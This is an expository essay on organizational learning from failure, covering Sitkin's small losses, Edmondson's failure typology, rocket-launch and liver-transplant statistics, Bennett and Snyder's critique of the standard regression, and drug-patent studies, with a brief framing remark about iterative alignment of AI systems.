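# Small losses and intelligent failure: when organizations learn from failure, and whether AI failures qualify

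## What the strategy of small losses claims

The strategy of small losses is the idea, from management research, that organizations learn more from modest failures in planned trials than from either a run of successes or a disaster. On this view, managers should arrange for such failures instead of trying to eliminate failure altogether. The idea goes back to Sim Sitkin, a professor of management at Duke University, who named it in the subtitle of *Learning Through Failure* (1992).

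Researchers in this field use "failure" for any outcome that falls short of what people intended or expected, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, distinguish failures from errors, which are tasks or routines carried out incorrectly. Giving a patient the wrong drug is an error, while a patient's death after surgery is a failure even if every member of the team worked correctly.

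Many hopes for keeping advanced AI systems under control rest on iterative alignment, which means making the systems behave as intended by finding and correcting failures in each generation. For this to work, developers must learn what they need to know from early failures, while the failures are still small. Whether there is time for that depends partly on how fast AI advances.

### From success and disaster to small losses

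Sitkin first argues that an organization that meets its targets has no obvious reason to look for a better way of working, so it repeats what it did. Levitt and March (1988) describe more generally how organizations turn conclusions about the past into routines, meaning the rules, procedures and habits that people then follow. Organizations also distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A result just above target therefore tends to count the same as one far above it, and a success that owed a good deal to luck can strengthen a routine as much as one that people earned.

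As success continues, people search less widely and check less often. NYU Stern's *Success and failure in cognitive learning*, a set of lecture slides, lists inertia, inattention and insularity among the effects of long success, and cites a finding that firms try fewer kinds of competitive moves after periods of high revenue. Repetition is harmless until conditions change, but by then nobody has tried the alternatives or knows where the routine is weak. According to a summary by ATD, an association for workplace trainers, Sitkin holds that most organizations make this worse by engineering failure out of their work. They lose the chance to find a weakness before it grows into a catastrophe.

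A catastrophe gets everyone's attention, but it also puts jobs, reputations and perhaps the organization itself at risk, and people in that position defend what they did and look for somebody to blame. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a paper older than Sitkin's, offers a theory that fits this part of the argument. It proposes that individuals, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, centralize control and fall back on what they already know how to do. That reaction can save an organization if the old response still fits the situation, but can destroy it if the situation is new. The support for the theory is modest. The studies of individuals date largely from the 1940s and 1950s, and the parallel between a person and an organization is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

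Some evidence even points the other way. Dahlin and colleagues report that accidents with higher costs and more injuries reduced later accidents more than minor ones did. They also report that organizations invested more in prevention, such as new railroad track, when an accident or product recall drew heavy press coverage. Publicity makes information about causes easier to find and puts reputations at stake, so the visibility that makes managers defensive may also force them to act. Sitkin's claim about large failures is probably the least secure part of his argument.

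A small failure misses a target, which interrupts the routine and gives people a reason to look for the cause. It doesn't threaten anyone's career, so people can say what happened, and the organization still has the money and time to act on what it learns.

But small failures are easy to ignore. Cannon and Edmondson (2005) observe in *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)* that organizations appoint commissions to investigate catastrophes and neglect the everyday failures that gave earlier warning. At the toy maker Mattel, chief executive Jill Barad missed her earnings guidance for four quarters in a row without acknowledging it. At HIH, an Australian insurance group that later collapsed, managers hid early problems from their own board. Small failures are also ignored for less deliberate reasons. According to The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning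 and Performance*, people filter out subtle threats, and groups silence dissent, especially where some members have much more power than others.

A small loss must therefore be large enough to draw attention but small enough to survive and study. Both limits depend on who bears the loss, since a setback that one company can treat as information may look to another like a step toward bankruptcy. *Less Likely to Fail* examined shipbuilding firms' decisions to expand factories after performance had dropped below what managers aspired to. Small firms took fewer risks than before, while large firms took as many or more, which the study explains by the resources that cushion them.

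### What makes a failure intelligent

Being small does not make a failure useful. A company can lose a modest sum through carelessness and learn only that it was careless. Sitkin therefore set five criteria for what he called an "intelligent failure". Rita McGrath, a strategy professor at Columbia Business School, restates them and explains the purpose of each. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, who did much to popularize Sitkin's term, gives four criteria of her own in *Intelligent Failures vs. Costly Mistakes* (2023).

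| Sitkin's criterion | Its purpose | Closest match in Edmondson's list |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | People know why things went wrong | A hypothesis behind the trial |
| Uncertain outcome | The result was not available in advance | New territory |
| Modest scale | No catastrophe follows | As small as possible |
| Quick response | Little time passes between the outcome and its interpretation | No match |
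| A domain familiar enough to learn from | People can make sense of the result | No match |
| No match | The trial serves some end | Pursuit of a goal |

Most of the differences are matters of wording or emphasis, but the one about novelty is more serious. Sitkin wants a familiar domain and Edmondson wants new territory, and taken literally the two demands conflict. A team that knows its field thoroughly can often predict the result, so it learns little from the failure. If the team knows nothing about its field, the failure will surprise it, but it won't be able to tell which of several possible causes was responsible, a problem researchers call causal ambiguity.

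One way to reconcile them is to test a question whose answer is unknown in a set-up that is otherwise known, so that a bad result can be traced to the unknown part. Edmondson comes close to this in Dialogue Review's *The art of failing well*, where she adds that people who fail intelligently have done their homework and considered what others already know. NC State's advice on designing useful failures is more explicit, recommending that uncertainties be kept to a minimum, with no more than one major one.

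British fertility clinics are an example of how the mixture can work. Dahlin and colleagues describe Stan and Vermeulen's comparison of private clinics, which could select patients with good prospects, and public clinics, which could not. The public clinics had more failed treatments at first, but they improved faster and became better at treating every kind of patient. Dahlin and colleagues take this as evidence that there is more to learn from hard problems. The result also fits the reconciliation above, since the procedure was familiar and the novelty came from the difficult patients.

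That solution doesn't work in a field where nearly everything is new, because nobody there can hold the rest of the set-up constant. Edmondson also uses "new territory" loosely. She counts a skill that is new to the learner, even if many others have mastered it, yet in the same essay she tells readers to use a playbook wherever one exists. The two lists seem to serve different purposes. Edmondson's is good for deciding whether anyone should have avoided a failure, but Sitkin's demand for familiarity matters more for deciding what a failure can teach.

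### Three types of failure

Edmondson's wider aim is to stop managers from treating all failures alike. *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (Edmondson, 2011) sorts them into three types, each calling for a different response.

A preventable failure is a failure to follow known good practice in familiar work. Burning a batch of cookies is an everyday example. Edmondson now calls this kind a "basic failure", and a single mistake is enough to cause one. The right response is to prevent such failures through training, checklists and immediate correction. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and colleagues start to diagnose it at once. If they cannot fix it within a minute, the line stops until they understand the problem.

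Complex failures have several causes that combine, none of which would have been enough alone. Edmondson's example is a missed meeting: you set the alarm for p.m. instead of a.m., left late, ran into traffic and had almost no fuel. The response is to catch small faults before they combine, and to investigate afterwards with people from every department involved. Électricité de France, which ran 58 nuclear plants when Edmondson wrote, tracked each one for anything slightly unusual, investigated it immediately and told all the other plants. In 2011 she classed complex failures as "unavoidable". In her later essay, she argues that people can prevent many of them by noticing and reporting small problems. This is partly a change of emphasis, as she already thought in 2011 that good practice could avert the serious ones.

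An intelligent failure comes from a small, planned trial that has an uncertain outcome and that people respond to quickly. For example, a cook might try an untested combination of ingredients on a small portion and find that it tastes bad. Burning a familiar recipe would not count. The response to an intelligent failure is to draw the lesson and try again, and Edmondson thinks managers should praise the people involved.

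Her business example is IDEO, a design firm that wanted to sell advice on strategy as well as product designs. It tried the new service with one mattress company and did not announce it publicly. The client did not change its product strategy, so the project failed. In response, IDEO hired people with business degrees and put some of the client's managers on the team, and the service later brought in more than a third of its revenue. The story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, because Edmondson chose a failure that was followed by success, and a reader cannot tell how many similar trials led nowhere.

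The typology is also hard to apply, because classifying a failure requires knowing its cause, which people often learn only after an investigation. Cookies may burn because the baker was inattentive, or because the thermostat was faulty and the pan unfamiliar. Managers who classify the failure before investigating it can easily end up retraining the baker when the thermostat and pan were the cause.

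### Blame and missing reports

Edmondson believes that managers err mostly toward blame. She asked executives what share of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, and they usually answered 2 to 5%. When she asked what share people treated as blameworthy, they answered 70 to 90%. These numbers are executives' estimates, since nobody drew a sample of failures and judged each one. They do show that many executives think their own organizations blame people far too often.

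The sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, which Dahlin and colleagues cite, offers a somewhat firmer comparison. Investigators had attributed 70 to 80% of a set of accidents to operator error, but a re-examination concluded that operators had caused only 30 to 40%. This does not confirm the executives' figures, because an operator can cause an accident without deserving blame for it. It does suggest that investigators too readily attribute accidents to the person nearest to them.

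This habit keeps organizations from learning about some failures, because people who expect punishment don't report the ones that nobody outside the team noticed. Blame may also misdirect attention. *Driven to Distraction* proposes that failures due to human error absorb an organization's attention and leave less for risks with other causes.

### Opportunity, motivation and ability

*Driven to Distraction* also describes the evidence on whether organizations learn from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting. Dahlin and colleagues try to organize it by asking what a person, team or organization needs in order to learn. Their answer is opportunity, motivation and ability.

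Opportunity means having information about failures and enough time to analyze it. Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to learning, which falls where managers punish failure. Ability is the skill and knowledge needed to change what one does. An organization can lack any one of the three while having the other two. An overworked team may have excellent records but no time to read them, and a team that has found the cause of a failure may still not know how to fix it.

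Dahlin and colleagues' most useful addition is to separate the process from the outcome. Good work usually leads to good results and bad work to bad ones, but not always. They call it a spurious success when bad work ends well, as when a driver reads messages at the wheel and arrives safely, and a spurious failure when good work ends badly, as when a surgeon does everything right and the patient dies. Where such cases are common, outcomes are a poor guide to what people should change. The risk is superstitious learning, which means drawing a confident lesson from an outcome that one's actions did not cause.

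Dahlin and colleagues hope this noise can help explain why safety improved so much more in transport than in hospitals. The risk of dying in a car accident had fallen by half over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while by one count the risk of dying from a hospital error had risen by 350%. They warn that part of the hospital increase reflects new definitions and better measurement, and that other researchers dispute the numbers. They conclude, more cautiously, that hospitals had improved little or not at all while transport became much less dangerous.

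### Five conditions for learning

Together, these accounts suggest that an organization is likely to learn from a failure when feedback is fast, the cause is clear, people have psychological safety, the stakes are modest, and the lesson carries over to the next case.

Sitkin's demand for a quick response requires fast feedback, since nobody can respond to a result before it arrives. The feedback delay is the time between an action and learning its result. Cannon and Edmondson give the example of a factory that keeps large stocks of half-finished goods, where workers discover a defect only after making many more units with the same flaw. Sometimes people get no feedback unless somebody builds a system to provide it. Even expert radiologists misread 10 to 15% of mammograms, and most had no way of knowing which ones. At the health care provider Kaiser Permanente, Kim Adcock used years of records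 to show each radiologist their own results.

Two of Sitkin's criteria, planned action and a familiar domain, reflect the need for a clear cause. A plan records what people expected, and familiarity helps them recognize what departed from it. Spurious successes and failures can still obscure the cause, because even a well-planned trial can turn out badly by chance. Repeating the trial helps, if the organization is able to.

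Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished for speaking up about errors and doubts. Neither list of criteria includes it, since both cover the trial and not the people who have to report on it. When Alan Mulally took over at Ford in 2006, he asked managers to mark their reports green, yellow or red. Every report came back green, although the company had lost several billion dollars the year before. Eventually one manager marked a product defect yellow. Mulally applauded, and reports in other colors soon followed. Encouragement alone may not be enough. Bank of America used real branches as laboratories and aimed for 30% of the experiments to fail, but employees' rewards were still based mainly on routine performance, and they remained reluctant to experiment until management changed the reward system. Much of the evidence on psychological safety comes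 from hospitals.

Sitkin himself adds the condition that the stakes be modest, and he notes that what counts as modest depends on the resources of whoever bears the loss. This condition is in tension with the last one, that the lesson should carry over, because the smaller and more sheltered a trial is, the less it may resemble the situation that people care about.

Edmondson describes a telephone company that tested high-speed internet service in a suburb before launching it across a large city. The company staffed the test with unusually expert and personable representatives, and the customers were educated and good with computers. The test went very well. In the citywide launch, the company missed 75% of its commitments and had 12,000 late orders. The test was small and safe, but it misled executives about the launch. Edmondson would have run it with limited support, unsophisticated customers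 and old computers, so that failures came early and resembled those in the launch. The next case may also arise at a different organization, which would then have to learn from the first one's experience. Researchers call this vicarious learning.

The five conditions do not include Sitkin's criterion of an uncertain outcome. That criterion helps classify a failure, but people can learn from preventable failures too, as Toyota's workers do when they trace a fault to its source. Leaving out ability, in Dahlin and colleagues' sense, is a bigger problem. The conditions describe a failure and its setting, so two companies could meet all five equally well even if only one employed engineers who could repair the fault. It is also unclear how many of the conditions must hold, or whether very fast feedback can make up for a cause that nobody fully understands.

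## Whether rocket makers learned more from failure than from success

Rocket launches are a good place to look for organizations that learn from failure. The result of a launch is usually quick and obvious, and an explosion is hard to hide. The next rocket often has the same design, so a lesson from one launch has a fair chance of applying to the next. Only one of the five conditions, modest stakes, is clearly missing, since even a rocket without a crew is expensive to lose.

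The success rate of launch attempts rose from about half in the 1950s to around 95% by the 1970s, according to the Engineering Ethics Blog (2014). It then stayed roughly the same for forty years, and 9 of 159 attempts failed in 2012 and 2013. We can't tell from these figures whether launch organizations learned more from failure or from success, because they were accumulating both at the same time.

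### The launch study

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tried to separate the effects of past successes from those of past failures. According to strategy+business's *Making the Most of Failure*, they collected data on more than 4,600 orbital launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including government space programs and commercial operators. About 9% of the launches (426) failed. The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome vary with other factors, to see how an organization's record affected the odds that its next launch would fail.

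Organizations that had already failed were less likely to fail later than organizations with no recorded failures, but past success had no comparable benefit. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes the two researchers as finding little "significant organizational learning from success", though they said it might occur in other industries.

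They also estimated how quickly the knowledge faded by adding a depreciation parameter to the model, which makes old experience count for less than new. After one year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held, knowledge from a failure would take about six years to fall by half, and knowledge from a success would take less than eight months.

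One plausible explanation is that organizations store knowledge from failure and knowledge from success differently. Dahlin and colleagues distinguish learning by doing, which is mostly automatic and hard to put into words, from analytical learning, in which people study an event and decide what to change. A failed launch leads to an investigation and a written report that engineers can consult years later. What a team learns during a successful launch may exist only in its members' habits and disappear when they leave or the procedure changes.

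But even the lessons of failure fade. Dahlin and colleagues report that recent accidents reduce future accidents more than older ones do. New routines may make the old lessons less relevant, or managers may turn to other goals once the shock has worn off.

The 34% is less reliable than the 89%. Each percentage is the rate of fading that best fits the launch record, not a measurement of what engineers remembered, so it depends on the rest of the model. If organizations learned almost nothing from success, the launch record contains very little information about how fast that knowledge faded.

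Some of the improvement after failure may also have occurred because the weakest organizations stopped launching. The Space Review reports that inexperienced companies with new rockets had a 57% chance of failure on their second launch and a 33% chance on their third. But many of these companies did not survive the second launch, and those that reached a third may have had better engineers or richer backers from the beginning, so the lower failure rate may not reflect learning. The same selection could affect any comparison between launches before and after a failure, because only organizations that survive their failures can accumulate many of them.

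### Whether larger failures taught more

Launch organizations also seem to have learned more from larger failures. *When Success Is Rare and Competitive* (Lapré and Cravey, 2022) cites the launch study among the evidence that larger failures contain more information. In announcing the result, the University of Colorado Denver said that organizations that "fail spectacularly" often do better in the long run. According to *strategy+business*, organizations were also poor at finding new knowledge in small failures and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. The best-known example is NASA's minimal investigation of foam that broke off a space shuttle the year before the same problem destroyed Columbia.

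This weakens the case for small losses, at least as a description of where organizations learn most. If Sitkin were right about that, small failures should have improved later launches more than spectacular ones. But the launch organizations may have learned little from small failures only because they hardly looked at them, which would leave his account partly intact.

Whether a failure counts as large also depends on who bears the loss. A national space agency can survive the explosion of an uncrewed rocket and spend months investigating it, so many of the large failures in the launch data may have been "small" in Sitkin's sense. If so, organizations can learn from larger failures than the phrase "small losses" suggests, but the finding doesn't show that they learn well from disasters.

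Both researchers nevertheless recommend paying attention to smaller events. Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, reports that Madsen suggests drawing lessons from less costly mistakes. Desai advises organizations to analyze small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones. Unlike Sitkin, he doesn't recommend seeking out failure. The advice is sensible, but the launch data provide little direct support for it. If organizations seldom learned from small failures, their records cannot show how much they would have gained by trying.

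### The standard equation

A more basic problem concerns the statistics. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that researchers who interviewed and observed people at work, such as Edmondson, found that organizations rarely learn from failure, while those who analyzed large sets of records mostly found strong evidence that they do. Bennett and Snyder suspected that the equation usually used to analyze the records was part of the reason for the disagreement.

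In its simplest form the equation is:

Failureₜ = α + β₁Sₜ₋₁ + β₂Fₜ₋₁ + ηXₜ + eₜ

Failureₜ is 1 if attempt number *t* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Sₜ₋₁ and Fₜ₋₁ are the numbers of successes and failures the organization has had before that attempt. X stands for other factors the researcher wants to hold constant, such as the year, and e is random error. β₁ measures how much each past success changes the chance of failure, and β₂ does the same for each past failure. If β₂ is negative, failures seem to make later failures less likely, and researchers interpret this as learning. If β₂ is also more negative than β₁, organizations seem to learn more from failure than from success.

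Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that use an equation of this kind, along with studies of airlines, railroads and heart surgeons. The studies differ in their details. Madsen and Desai, for example, used a logistic model and allowed the effect of experience to fade over time.

### How the equation finds learning in random data

To test the equation, Bennett and Snyder invented data in which nobody could have learned anything. They generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. Such a series contains ten failures on average, and the one they use as an example happened to contain six. Its first failure came on the eleventh attempt:

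| Attempt | Past successes | Past failures | Failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| … | … | 0 | No |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | No |
| 13 | 11 | 1 | No |

The equation controls for past failures, so it in effect compares attempts that have the same number of failures before them. The first eleven attempts have no failures before them. The first ten succeeded and the eleventh failed, when the count of past successes was at its highest. A straight line fitted to those eleven attempts therefore slopes upward, with the estimated chance of failure rising by about 4.5 percentage points for every success, even though the true chance was 1% throughout.

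The next group starts at attempt 12, ends with the second failure, and has the same shape. Every later group does too, because each failure ends one group and starts the next. The only possible exception is the final group, whose line is flat if the data end before another failure. The average of several upward slopes and at most one flat one must be upward. In the equation, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely, whatever process produced the data. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

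Waiting for a bus works the same way. Each wait ends when a bus comes, so the bus always arrives in the last minute of the wait. Someone who fitted a separate line to each wait would conclude that a bus becomes more likely the longer one waits, even if buses arrived at random.

This false slope makes the equation predict a higher and higher chance of failure as successes pile up, though the actual chance isn't rising. The only other count in the equation is the number of past failures, so its coefficient has to be negative to bring the prediction back down. Learning from failure would also produce a negative coefficient, so the two look the same.

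In Bennett and Snyder's example, the chance of failure was only 1%, yet each past failure seemed to reduce it by 3.1 percentage points. Each past success seemed to raise it by 0.014 points. Both results were statistically significant. When the researchers counted only past successes, the false result disappeared and the coefficient for successes was almost exactly zero.

The proof is exact only for a version of the equation that estimates a separate effect for having had one failure, two failures and so on. The standard equation makes every additional failure count the same, so the proof doesn't apply exactly, but Bennett and Snyder use simulations to show that the problem remains. They also say that additional controls or other changes to the variables may reduce or remove the problem.

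### Why the false results look significant

The second flaw is in the significance test. Researchers divide a coefficient by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a t-statistic. They normally call a result significant if the t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because when there is no real effect, chance produces such values only about 5% of the time. The 5% figure holds only if the data meet certain assumptions, and running totals of past results can violate them.

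A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the long-run share of attempts that succeed. After *t* − 1 attempts, one would expect *p*(*t* − 1) successes. The actual number will be somewhat above or below this, and *z* can stand for the difference:

Sₜ₋₁ = p(t − 1) + z

Fₜ₋₁ = (1 − p)(t − 1) − z

Every extra success means one failure fewer, so the same *z* appears in both lines with opposite signs. Putting these into the standard equation, and leaving out the other factors, gives:

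Failureₜ = α + [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)](t − 1) + (β₁ − β₂)z + eₜ

The two counts can now be written as a steady trend over time and the quantity *z*. The coefficient on *z* is the difference between the effect of a success and the effect of a failure, which is what these studies are meant to measure. But *z* is a random walk, a running total of random steps. A lucky early success stays in the total permanently, and *z* can move further from zero as the steps accumulate.

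Statisticians say such a series has a unit root, and they have known for decades that ordinary significance tests can give misleading results on it. Bennett and Snyder repeated their simulation 1,000 times, with new random data each time. T-statistics beyond 1.96 should have appeared in about 5% of cases but appeared in closer to half.

A larger sample doesn't help, since the average t-statistic was about as misleading with millions of simulated attempts as with a thousand. A higher failure rate doesn't help either, and if anything it made the problem slightly worse. This matters for rockets, which failed about nine times as often as the simulated attempts.

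The unit root problem may affect the launch study less. The problem arises because old results keep their full weight forever, whereas Madsen and Desai reduced that weight each year. If the weights fall fast enough, the totals no longer wander without limit. It is uncertain whether they fell fast enough to make the study's significance tests reliable, particularly for failures, which lost only 11% of their weight each year.

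### The liver transplant test

Bennett and Snyder next tried the equation on real records. The United Network for Organ Sharing keeps data on every liver transplant in the United States, including the exact dates of surgery and death. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after, which happened in just over 1% of cases.

They used the standard equation on 41,704 transplants at 99 hospitals that had started their programs in 1989 or later, so that no hospital's earlier history was missing from the data. They ran it on the real deaths and on deaths a computer had assigned to patients at random.

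| Change in the chance of death within a day | Random deaths | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|
| For each earlier death at the hospital | −0.35 points | −0.17 points |
| For each 100 earlier survivals | +0.40 points | +0.18 points |

All four results were highly significant. The random deaths, from which no hospital could have learned anything, produced an effect twice as large as the one in the right-hand column. A researcher who saw only that column would conclude that hospitals learned from their failures and grew careless with success.

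The random column may also explain why organizations seem to learn so much more from failure than from success. There were about 84 survivals for every death, and the coefficient for one death was about 87 times the coefficient for one survival. The two ratios should roughly match. If the chance of failure has no trend over time, the effects of all the successes and all the failures must approximately cancel, so the rarer outcome has the larger effect per event. Rocket launches had nearly ten successes for every failure, so a simple version of the equation could make each failure seem about ten times as influential as each success, even if launch organizations had learned from neither.

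To avoid both flaws, Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only failures, and only those among a fixed number of recent attempts:

Failureₜ = α + β × (failures in the last *n* attempts) + ηXₜ + eₜ

Leaving out the successes removes the induced slope, and the fixed window stops the total from growing without limit. They checked this on simulated data with a 10% failure rate and a window of five attempts. The estimates averaged zero when there was no learning, and they matched the true effect on average when each recent failure lowered the chance of another by one percentage point.

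Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to more than 111,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011, starting with a window of one operation. If a hospital's previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of death was about 0.74 percentage points higher, which they put at about 70% above the usual risk. The estimate is imprecise, and the true risk after a death could be anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. When they looked at each of the ten previous transplants separately, only the most recent was associated with the outcome. They found little evidence of learning from failure.

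That result is only limited evidence against the idea of learning from failure, because it covers a short period. Transplants were almost nine days apart on average, so ten of them took about three months. A hospital that spent six months investigating a death and then changed its procedure would show no improvement in that time. Madsen and Desai's central claim was that lessons from failure last for years, and a test of the next few attempts provides little evidence about that.

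A temporary problem at a hospital, such as a shortage of experienced staff, could also cause two deaths in a row and hide whatever people learned from the first. The records identify hospitals but not surgeons, so they cannot show whether a particular surgeon improved.

The cause of a failure is also clearer for rockets than for transplants. A transplant patient may be so ill that excellent surgery cannot save them, which makes the death what Dahlin and colleagues call a spurious failure. A rocket launch has no equivalent of the patient's illness, and engineers can redesign a faulty part before the next launch. It would not be surprising if rocket makers learned from failure and transplant teams mostly did not. Bennett and Snyder allow that differences between settings may explain part of the conflict in the research.

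### What survives of the claim

Bennett and Snyder did not re-run the launch study, and they say their argument doesn't refute it or show that organizations fail to learn. But the argument does remove the assurance that the usual results are unlikely to have arisen by chance. Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* announced a prize for the paper nine years after it appeared, and the awards committee called the flaw it identified "fundamental". The committee thought the same flaw might affect research on companies' experience with mergers and alliances, and that without a remedy, qualitative studies of learning from failure are more informative than the large statistical ones.

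However, the flaw doesn't easily explain every result in the field. It biases results toward showing that failures help and successes hurt, but KC, Staats and Gino found nearly the reverse among heart surgeons, who improved with their own successes and got worse after their own failures. A faulty significance test may still have made that finding look firmer than it was.

Later work on Formula One racing suggests that the kind of failure matters more than whether the outcome was a failure or a success. Lapré and Cravey studied 21,487 driver entries in races from 1950 to 2017, and separated car breakdowns from accidents and collisions that they attributed to the driver. A breakdown raised a driver's probability of winning the next race by 1.9%, and a teammate's win raised it by 1.8%. Drivers also learned from their own wins, but not from their driving failures.

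Teams learned from car failures but not from driver failures, which fits the condition that the cause be clear. A team can often trace a breakdown to a particular part. When Jackie Stewart's drive shaft failed at Monaco in 1969, the investigation led to a bad batch of couplings that a supplier's inspection had missed. It is usually harder to say why a driver misjudged a corner, and easier to blame the track or another driver. Lapré and Cravey's study uses the kind of accumulated-experience measures that Bennett and Snyder criticize, so its exact percentages should be treated with caution. But a method generally biased toward finding learning from failure would not obviously show learning from broken cars and none from bad driving.

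Experiments on individuals count against any general law that failure teaches more than success. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found in 2019 that people learned less from failure than from success. Critics replied that participants may have repeated their first wrong guess to keep their answers consistent. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”* accepts this explanation for some versions of the experiment but rejects it for the original one. These experiments don't directly contradict the launch study, because an organization with investigators and written records may learn better from failure than a person answering questions alone.

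It is still a reasonable hypothesis that rocket makers learned more from failure than from success, but the statistical support is weaker than it first seemed. A failed launch prompts a search for causes that a successful one usually doesn't, and that search plausibly makes the next rocket safer. There is much less reason to believe that failure taught rocket makers several times as much as success, or that their knowledge from success faded at anything like the estimated rate.

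For future research, Bennett and Snyder propose asking whether failures help more at organizations that follow a particular practice, such as a formal review after every failure. This would be more useful than asking whether failures help on average. The equation avoids the induced slope as long as it leaves out the running count of successes. Researchers could also test the five conditions one at a time this way, for instance by comparing launch organizations that punished engineers for reporting faults with those that did not.

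## Abandoned patents and serious errors at drug companies

Drug companies often abandon ideas, and their patents leave a public record of when. *Fail often, fail big, and fail fast?* (Khanna, Güler and Nerkar, 2015) used this record to run probably the most direct test of whether small failures help. Launch records couldn't provide such a test because rocket organizations seldom studied their small failures.

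### Counting small failures

Drug companies usually patent a potential treatment years before they know whether it will reach the market. To keep a US patent in force, they have to pay a renewal fee about every four years. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *A prescription for innovation* puts the fee at around $15,000, which is trivial next to the billions a successful drug can earn. Companies still let many patents lapse, and Khanna and colleagues counted each lapse as a small failure.

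The study covered 97 drug companies from 1980 to 2002. About 36% of their 156,267 patents had lapsed by 2002. The eventual share was probably higher, because no renewal fee had yet come due on the newest patents.

The questions in the paper's title correspond to three measures. "Often" is the number of patents that lapsed. "Big" is how important they were, judged by how many later patents cited them. "Fast" is how early they lapsed, for example after four years rather than twelve. The researchers then looked at how many new patents each company obtained and how often other patents cited those.

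Inventors cite earlier work that they build on, so citations are a common measure of a patent's quality, but a noisy one. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patent for a method of swinging on a swing, issued to a five-year-old. It had 20 citations by 2022, some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Patent examiners, rather than inventors, had added many of the 20.

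Companies with more lapsed patents later produced fewer new ones, but the new ones received more citations. The same was true of companies whose lapsed patents were more important or had lapsed earlier. Nerkar told UNC Kenan-Flagler that the fall in the number of patents was "a big surprise".

The rise in citations is roughly what Sitkin would predict, especially as early failures were associated with better research than late ones. It also fits his view that a failure must be large enough to notice, because lapses of more important patents were associated with larger improvements, though even the most important lapse was small compared with the loss of a rocket.

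### How scientists learn that a patent has lapsed

To understand these results, the researchers interviewed patent attorneys at drug companies and four scientists who had worked at companies in the sample. Scientists report their discoveries to the company's intellectual property office, where attorneys decide which ones to patent and which patents to renew. The attorneys consider the discovery itself, the company's strategy, and how other patents from the same laboratory have done.

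The scientists said that losing a single patent was common and didn't mean much, but someone who lost several over time might change direction. They also heard about these losses from a distance, because the attorneys usually work at headquarters and the laboratories may be in other countries. Some scientists value their independence and don't welcome advice from headquarters.

Lapsed patents meet the five conditions only in part. The stakes are modest, and scientists have little to fear from a lapse because it happens to everyone. But the feedback is slow and the cause is often unclear. A scientist may not know whether the company dropped a patent because the chemistry was poor or because its strategy had changed. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that most statistical evidence of learning from failure comes from settings where causes are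 fairly clear and failures are rare. In drug research, causes are often unclear and failures are common, and their theory allows that some failed experiments can make later success less likely.

The interviews explain scientists' slow response better than they explain the drop in companies' patents. Scientists may have abandoned weak lines of research and had fewer discoveries to report. But the attorneys may instead have become harder to please, in which case the drop would have little to do with scientists learning.

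### Failure or pruning

Whether a lapsed patent counts as a failure is debatable. The company once thought the idea worth protecting and now won't pay $15,000 to keep the patent, so it has presumably lost hope in the idea. But managers decide when to let a patent lapse. They may do so long after the experiments went badly, and some give up more readily than others.

*Entangled decisions* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, treats a lapsed patent as a "termination", meaning that the company has abandoned work it no longer considers promising. The researchers argue that managers are less likely to terminate an invention closely tied to others in the same research program, because the decision is harder to think through. If so, two companies with equally disappointing research could have very different numbers of lapsed patents.

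This leaves open the possibility that better-run companies prune more patents, without any learning from failure. Suppose a company files ten patents a year, of which five will each receive ten citations and five will each receive two, for an average of six. The company then hires a stricter head of intellectual property, who stops filing the weak five and lets similar old patents lapse. Lapses go up, new patents fall by half, and the average number of citations per new patent rises to ten, even though the scientists are doing the same research as before.

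Strict pruning can raise the average quality of a company's patents, but it can't by itself produce better discoveries. In this example, total citations fall from 60 to 50. Comparing each company only with its own past wouldn't rule out pruning as an explanation, since a company can become stricter over time.

Khanna's doctoral dissertation, *Learning From Small Failures* (2015), offers some evidence that more than pruning is involved. Khanna used lapsed patents from 76 drug companies to study which failures help. Research performance improved as a company's failures became more closely related to one another, but past a certain point it declined. Performance was worse when failed experiments used more familiar knowledge.

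Learning explains the difference between familiar and unfamiliar knowledge more easily than pruning does, because a company has less to discover from another failure in a field it already knows well. If the benefit came only from dropping weak patents, it should appear whether or not the knowledge in them was familiar. Related failures may help because scientists can compare them and narrow down the cause. Another possible explanation is that a company that keeps failing with familiar knowledge is working in a field where the good ideas have run out.

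Bennett and Snyder's induced slope is less of a worry here, because Khanna and colleagues used lapses to predict the number and quality of new patents rather than further lapses. These companies probably did learn something from small failures, but nobody has separated the effect of learning from the effect of pruning patents.

### What companies did after serious errors

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied much larger failures in the same industry. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they developed a theory from NASA's two space shuttle accidents and tested it on all the companies that introduced a newly approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 (33%) had a serious error in those years, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines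 Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*.

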